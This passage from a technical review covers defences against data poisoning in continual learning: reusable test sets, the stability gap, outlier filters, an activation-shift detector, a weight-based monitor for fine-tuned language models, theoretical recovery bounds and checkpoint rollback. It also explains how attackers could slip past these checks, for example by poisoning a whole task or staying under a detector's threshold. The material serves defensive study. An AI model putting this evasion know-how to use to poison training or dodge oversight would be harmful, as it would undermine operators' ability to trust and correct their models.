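A test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers learn something about it from each result and may come to favour updates that suit its particular examples. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by revealing only whether an update passed. That still gives developers a little information, which they can use to choose the next update. Ten updates could lead to 1,023 different tests, depending on which earlier ones passed. Dividing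 the 5% error allowance equally among all of them would raise the number of examples needed from 345 to about 1,250. Their own methods use the allowance more efficiently. When an update passes, its share goes to later tests, and some versions also account for how similar successive updates are. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more of the good updates while still controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

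The assumption that no one is trying to defeat the test is reasonable for developers but not for an attacker. A supplier who learned the old-task scores after every delivery could adjust the next batch to keep forgetting just under the limit, so the supplier should be told neither the scores nor whether the update passed. Replacing part of each test set from time to time also helps, if fresh examples are available.

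### When to test

The operator should test every old task after each update and again after the next one, because some damage appears only after that second update. Some operators should also test during training, because a model can lose an old task and recover it before the update ends.

De Lange and colleagues discovered this temporary drop, which they called the stability gap, by testing old tasks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. With replay on Split MNIST, the lowest accuracy on old tasks averaged 73% when they tested at every step, 77% at every tenth step and 91% at every hundredth. On Split CIFAR-10, every old task fell to zero at some point. When they tested at every hundredth step, they missed one task's fall to zero in two of the five runs.

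The gap also appeared with EWC, SI, LwF and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which blocks conflicting steps. De Lange and colleagues attribute it to these protections having little effect at the start of a task, so the learner loses some knowledge before relearning it. The gap was larger when successive tasks had less in common. As the angle between three sets of rotated digits grew from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by less than 7 percentage points, but the lowest accuracy on old tasks fell from 94% to 69%.

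Keeping all the old data does not prevent these drops. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents on simple balancing problems in three versions, each presenting the sensor readings differently. The agents kept practising every earlier version while learning a new one. With all four algorithms, performance on an earlier version still dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely.

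Optimizers probably also contribute to the drop. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that optimizers with momentum, such as Adam, tend to overshoot when the task changes, and that resetting the momentum often makes the drop smaller. Two newer methods also aim to reduce it. The optimizer in *STABLE* (2026) pulls the parameters back harder just after a switch, and *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) introduces the new task gradually.

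A clean learner's accuracy on an old task may drop to zero in the middle of an update, so a low score at that point is weak evidence of poisoning by itself. The operator should judge by the final score or compare the whole accuracy curve with one from a clean run. An update that stops early, while the model is still recovering, can look like an attack.

The drop matters more if people use the model while it is still learning. De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause such drops on purpose. The operator of such a system needs to either test the model during training or serve users a frozen copy until the update is complete. The tests can run on snapshots of the model on a separate machine, so that training doesn't have to pause.

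Frequent testing also requires larger test sets, because the lowest of hundreds of noisy scores will be low partly by chance. On Split MNIST, the largest short-term drop measured about 21 points with either the full test set or 1,000 images per task, but 28 points with 100 images per task.

### If nobody may keep the old data

Some operators cannot keep their old data, as Han and colleagues said, but most of them still have something to test with. The easiest option is a small test set from people who consent. A firm that must delete the records of 100,000 customers can ask a few hundred of them for permission to keep theirs for testing, and even 42 examples per task are enough to catch a 30-point fall among ten tasks. Such a set will miss small losses and damage to groups who rarely agree to take part, and it shrinks as people withdraw consent.

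Another organization could hold the tests. A hospital might keep its own scans, run each new version of a supplier's model on them and report only a pass or a fail for each task. Feng and colleagues recommend one-word results like these in their 2022 study, though ten results per update reveal more than one. The arrangement fails if the law requires the other organization to delete its copy of the data too. The tests may also become outdated, because an outside organization may not notice that the old task has changed.

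In principle, an operator can use synthetic examples without anyone's permission. Abbasi and colleagues found that images reconstructed from the model guided their attack about as well as real old data did. Such images evidently retain much of what matters about an old task, so they might also work for defence, though the study did not use them to test for forgetting. The operator would have to make them from the last trusted version of the model before the update, then keep them unchanged, because images made from the updated model would reflect any changes the update had caused.

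A test on these images measures agreement with the old model, since that model supplied the labels. It can't detect forgetting in any part of the task that the reconstruction leaves out. It may also miss an attack by someone who can read the parameters, because they can make similar images and design the poison to keep the model's answers on them unchanged. If the images closely resemble real people or records, keeping them also raises the privacy problem they were meant to avoid.

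The last substitute needs inputs from the old task but no labels. The operator runs the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs and counts how often they disagree. Accuracy cannot have fallen by more than the share of inputs where they disagree, because every newly wrong answer is a changed answer. If they disagree on 2% of a representative sample, the update lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. A fall from 90% to 60% would produce disagreement on at least 30% of inputs, which should stand out against a clean update that changes 5 or 10%.

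High disagreement is harder to interpret, because some of the changes may be corrections. Kübler and colleagues found that two compressed versions of the same model each switched between right and wrong on about 9% of questions, but one lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other lost none. Rerunning the original model, or moving it to different hardware or software, caused switches on 1.3 to 2.8% of questions. Disagreement is therefore best used to approve an update when few answers change, or to choose which inputs a person should label.

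The inputs must also come from the earlier task being tested. If the operator uses inputs that arrive on the day of the update, most may belong to the new task, and the two versions' answers will differ because only the updated one was trained on it. A home robot that isn't allowed to store pictures of a room could keep both versions of its model for a week and compare their answers as it moves around, deleting each image immediately afterward. The comparison wouldn't cover any room the robot didn't enter that week.

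## Warning signs that need no old data, and undoing an update

An operator with no old-task test set still has the new data, the model before and after the update, and the training records. Any of these may contain signs that often accompany an attack, such as odd training examples or an unusually large change in the model. The operator has to infer forgetting from these signs because none of them measures it.

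### Filtering the new data

The operator can try to remove suspicious examples before training. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of a new task's data and tested four filters, each allowed to remove between 1% and 5% of the examples. Removing 5% at random would find about 5% of the poison.

The simplest filter removes the examples furthest from their class average. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the bulk of the data and removes what lies outside. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly and removes the examples that end up alone in the fewest splits. The local outlier factor identifies examples in sparser regions than their neighbours. Liu and Ditzler ran each filter on raw pixels and on deep features, the internal values that a network trained on the first task computes for each image. The table gives the percentage of the poison each filter found when it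 could remove 5% of the data. The Rotation MNIST test used only the digits 0 and 1.

| Filter and input | Rotation MNIST: mislabelled | Rotation MNIST: altered | Split CIFAR-10: mislabelled | Split CIFAR-10: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw pixels | 98.5 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Distance, deep features | 96.4 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| One-class SVM, raw pixels | 67.1 | 17.9 | 52.5 | 16.9 |
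| One-class SVM, deep features | 66.0 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Isolation forest, raw pixels | 76.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| Isolation forest, deep features | 81.7 | 6.8 | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor, raw pixels | 19.2 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| Local outlier factor, deep features | 29.8 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 2.9 |

On the digits, the distance filter found nearly all the mislabelled examples, because a 0 labelled as a 1 looks nothing like the average 1. An altered image stays much closer to its class average. Suppose a typical image lies 7 units from that average and the furthest 5% lie more than 9 units away. With an ε of 0.1, changing all 784 pixels moves an image at most 2.8 units. If the direction of that change is unrelated to how the image already differs from the average, its distance increases only from 7 to about 7.5. On Split CIFAR-10, three of the four filters found fewer altered images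 than random removal would, probably because some ordinary photographs are more unusual than the poisoned ones.

The one-class SVM did much better on Split CIFAR-10, where it found 57.7% of the poisoned images from their deep features. But it found only 16.9% from raw pixels, and about 18% on the digits with either input, so an operator could not have known in advance that deep features would work on Split CIFAR-10. It also removed almost eight clean images for every poisoned one. The changes to the poisoned images are too faint to see, so a person reviewing the removed images would struggle to tell which were poisoned.

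Filtering also worked best at 1% poison, where there was least damage to prevent. In the main experiments, that amount had lowered accuracy on the first Split CIFAR-10 task by only 1.4 points. Liu and Ditzler report how much poison the filters removed but not how much the model forgot after filtering, so it is unclear whether removing half the poison would prevent half the damage.

### When the whole task is poisoned

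All four filters compare each example with the rest of the data and assume that poisoned examples are rare. That assumption is reasonable for a large collection from many sources, but in continual learning a single supplier may provide a whole task. If the supplier poisons one task in ten, the poison makes up about a tenth of the data across the sequence but all of the data in that update. Pawlak and colleagues argue that most standard defences therefore do not suit continual learning.

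If the supplier blurs every image, the average of each class is also blurred, so the blurred images look normal compared with it. Removing 5% of them leaves a task that is still entirely poisoned. If a few images remain sharp, the filter may remove those instead. Comparing the delivery with earlier tasks does not help, because a new task is supposed to look different.

A newer filter, from *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar assumption. It divides each class into two groups by deep features and sets aside the tighter group, because images with the same trigger tend to resemble each other. If the smaller group holds more than 35% of the class, the filter usually keeps the whole class, since some classes naturally contain two kinds of image. Lin, Ye and colleagues tested it with 5% poison, but if an attacker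 put the trigger on half of the images in a class, the filter would normally keep all of them.

Filters can also remove useful data. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, filtering alone cut the backdoor's success rate to 3.2%, but clean accuracy was only 55.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the loss of difficult but harmless images. Accuracy rose to about 90% after they added more training and restored some images with corrected labels. But in another experiment, the full system reached 91.4% without this correction step, so the discarded images probably don't explain the whole shortfall.

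### How much the update changed the model

An operator can also compare the model before and after training. Pawlak and colleagues propose a detector that does this without old data or clean examples of the new task. The operator saves the model, trains it on the new task, and runs that task's data through both versions. For each layer, the detector averages the activations (the values the layer passes on) in each version and measures the distance $d$ between the two averages.

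The detector adds up these distances layer by layer and measures how steeply the total rises. With $L$ layers, this comes to roughly

$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{d_2+d_3+\dots+d_L}{L-1}\right)$$

so β is larger when the average activations have changed more. To set a threshold α, the operator trains several times on one trusted task from early in the sequence, with different random seeds, and takes a high value from the resulting angles. The detector treats a later task as poisoned if β is greater than α.

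For example, if one task produces distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in four layers, the last three average 0.4 and the angle is about 22 degrees. If another task produces distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the last three average 0.9 and the angle is about 42 degrees. With a threshold of 30 degrees, the operator would reject only the second task.

Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100, using their own image corruptions as poison. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that raised an alarm at each threshold. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the trusted angles.

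| Threshold | Clean tasks (false alarms) | Every class corrupted | Half the classes corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum plus interquartile range | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Maximum | 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 2 | 85 | 70 |
| Maximum minus interquartile range | 9 | 95 | 70 |
| 75th percentile | 20 | 95 | 80 |

The detector found most of the poisoned tasks with most threshold settings, but it missed more of the "bait" attacks, which corrupt only half the classes. Those attacks can do more harm, as they did to LwF on CIFAR-10.

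The false-alarm rate is uncertain. Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 92% clean tasks and 8% poisoned ones, but their reported percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones for each attack. A 2% rate would then be one false alarm in 45 clean tasks, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about 12%. The clean tasks also came from a single dataset and had the same number of classes as the task used to set the threshold. Real tasks vary more, and an unusual clean task could change the model as much as a poisoned one.

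The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers poison 8% of 1,000 tasks, corrupting every class, and the operator uses the 90th-percentile threshold. The detector finds about 68 of the 80 poisoned tasks and raises about 20 false alarms, so 77% of the alarms are real. If attackers poison only 1% of the tasks, the detector finds 8 or 9 of the 10 and raises about 22 false alarms, so 28% of the alarms are real.

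### Attacks the detector could miss

The detector measures activations on new-task data, so it could miss an update that changes the model's answers to old inputs without unusually large changes in how it processes new ones. Pawlak and colleagues did not test it against gradient imitation, BrainWash, or an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. Milder image corruptions are harder to detect but also do less damage, so the detector might at least limit how much damage an attacker can do with them. There is no evidence of the same trade-off for poison designed to cause forgetting.

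Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply a related idea to language models. They compare a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning to find the directions in which the update most changed its internal activity. While the model is in use, they flag any exchange whose activity along those directions falls outside the normal range. They tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or suppress harmful content. The method flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter in one model, 36% about dangerous biology and hacking in another, and 95% about harmful content in the third. It flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary conversations.

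This method needs no labelled old-task examples, but it can reveal a loss only when someone asks about the forgotten subject. Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the forgotten subjects from the conversations they used to set the normal range. An operator who does not know what the model has forgotten could not do that, so questions about an old task that people use every day would soon count as normal. The main purpose of these updates was to make the model forget. If forgetting were a side effect of learning a useful skill, it might be harder to find among the larger changes.

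### What theory can guarantee

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* examines when a learner that uses a penalty can recover from poison, meaning that its error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows. Recovery depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether they push the data in a consistent direction (a shift) or average out to zero (noise).

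| Tasks poisoned | Size of changes | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Bounded | Shift | No guarantee |
| A fixed share | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Error shrinks to zero with the proposed check |
| A fixed share | Bounded | Noise | Error shrinks to zero, faster with a redesigned penalty |

The proof for shifts uses a model with a single parameter, which learns an unknown number from one noisy observation per task. After task $t$, its estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new observation. The penalty sets the weight $c_t$ on the old estimate, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the attacker adds Δ to every observation, the average error $e$ after $T$ tasks is

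$$e_T = \Delta + (c_1c_2\cdots c_T)\,(e_0-\Delta)$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error. If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the error settles at Δ. If it does not, the model never fully corrects its initial error, even without an attacker. Suppose the true number is 10 and the attacker adds 2 each time. A learner that follows the data will end up at 12.

No other learning method could do better in this example without outside information, because an honest supplier would provide the same data if the true number were 12. The result comes more from missing information than from a weakness specific to penalties. The theorem is about an attacker who poisons a fixed share of tasks, but the attacker in this example poisons all of them, so we can infer little from the example about an attacker who reaches only one task in ten.

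For attacks that poison only a few tasks, the paper proposes checking each update against the one before it. A large update is ambiguous by itself, because the latest task may be poisoned or may be correcting damage from an earlier one. The check combines the last two parameter changes to cancel the influence of everything before them. A high score suggests that one of the last two tasks is poisoned but does not show which, so the operator undoes both updates.

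The paper proves that this works for a linear model if one set of parameters suits every task, the attacker changes only the labels, and the operator knows how noisy the labels normally are. With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, the error is then at most proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon_{\text{fa}}\,T}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{fa}}$ is the chance of a false alarm that the operator accepts over the whole sequence. With the same number of poisoned tasks, ten times as many tasks in total reduce this limit by a factor of ten, while doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples it. Accepting fewer false alarms also raises the limit, because the threshold has to be higher and larger attacks can pass.

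These assumptions exclude the clean-label attacks of most concern here and much of what makes forgetting a hard problem, because if the same parameters suit every task, a model can learn a new task well without losing an old one. The paper argues that the linear model is still useful because many systems train only the last layer of a pretrained network, and large networks can behave almost linearly when their parameters change little.

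In experiments with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the check identified every attack, both in a pretrained image model and in a small network trained from scratch. The pretrained model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked run, even though undoing two updates per alarm could discard up to 20 tasks. The experiments raised an alarm when the score was far above its recent average, which is a simpler rule than the one in the proof. For a model with a million parameters, the exact check has to store about 3 trillion numbers, though an approximation reduces this to a few million.

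If an attacker adds noise to nearly every task, rejecting all the suspicious updates would leave almost nothing to learn from. For this case, the paper redesigns the penalty to resist changes in the directions where noise would do the most harm. The proof that this speeds up learning applies only when those directions stay the same throughout.

### Records of the training run

Investigators can use training logs to check which supplier's data went into an update and whether the system replayed the planned amount of old data. But normal-looking logs do not show that the model has kept its old abilities. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) found that an insider could worsen forgetting while mostly passing audits of the mix of replayed data.

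### Undoing an update

After an alarm, the simplest remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model. In the scheme Pawlak and colleagues propose, the operator saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters) before each task. If the detector raises an alarm after training, the operator restores the checkpoint and moves on to the next task. They tested the detector but do not report how well a learner performs over a whole sequence of tasks with the full scheme.

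Restoring a checkpoint brings back the old abilities exactly as they were, which further training cannot guarantee. But the checkpoint must include everything the learner carries from one task to the next, including importance values, stored examples and any replay generator. In the delayed attack by Kang and colleagues, the generator passes the wrong labels on to the next update, so restoring only the classifier would leave the cause of the damage in place.

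A late alarm makes recovery harder. If task 4 was poisoned and the alarm comes after task 7, returning to the checkpoint from before task 7 keeps the poison. Returning to the checkpoint from before task 4 removes it but also removes tasks 5, 6 and 7, which the operator can retrain only if their data still exist. Operators should keep at least two earlier checkpoints, because some damage appears only during the next update. They should also keep each task's data at least as long as those checkpoints, where the law allows.

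If a task is skipped because of a false alarm, the model never learns it. When that task introduces ten new classes, the model will get every image from those classes wrong. Over 100 clean updates, the model would miss about two tasks at a false-alarm rate of 2% and about 20 at 20%. With the check that undoes two updates at a time, it could miss up to twice as many. Unusual tasks, such as a driving system's first data from snow, would probably be missed most often, and they may be the ones the model most needs to learn.

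Whether to skip a task depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier example, when 77% of alarms are real, skipping is better if losing old abilities would be at least 0.3 times as bad as missing the new task. When only 28% are real, the loss would have to be at least about 2.6 times as bad. At that rate, an operator might still skip the task for a medical system but not for a photo-sorting app.

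The operator can delay the decision by keeping the old version in service while looking for a small trusted sample of the new task, as after a failed old-task test. If the system always knows which task an input belongs to, it can use the old version for old tasks and the updated version for the new one. This requires storing and running two models, but it preserves both the old abilities and the new skill if the alarm is false.
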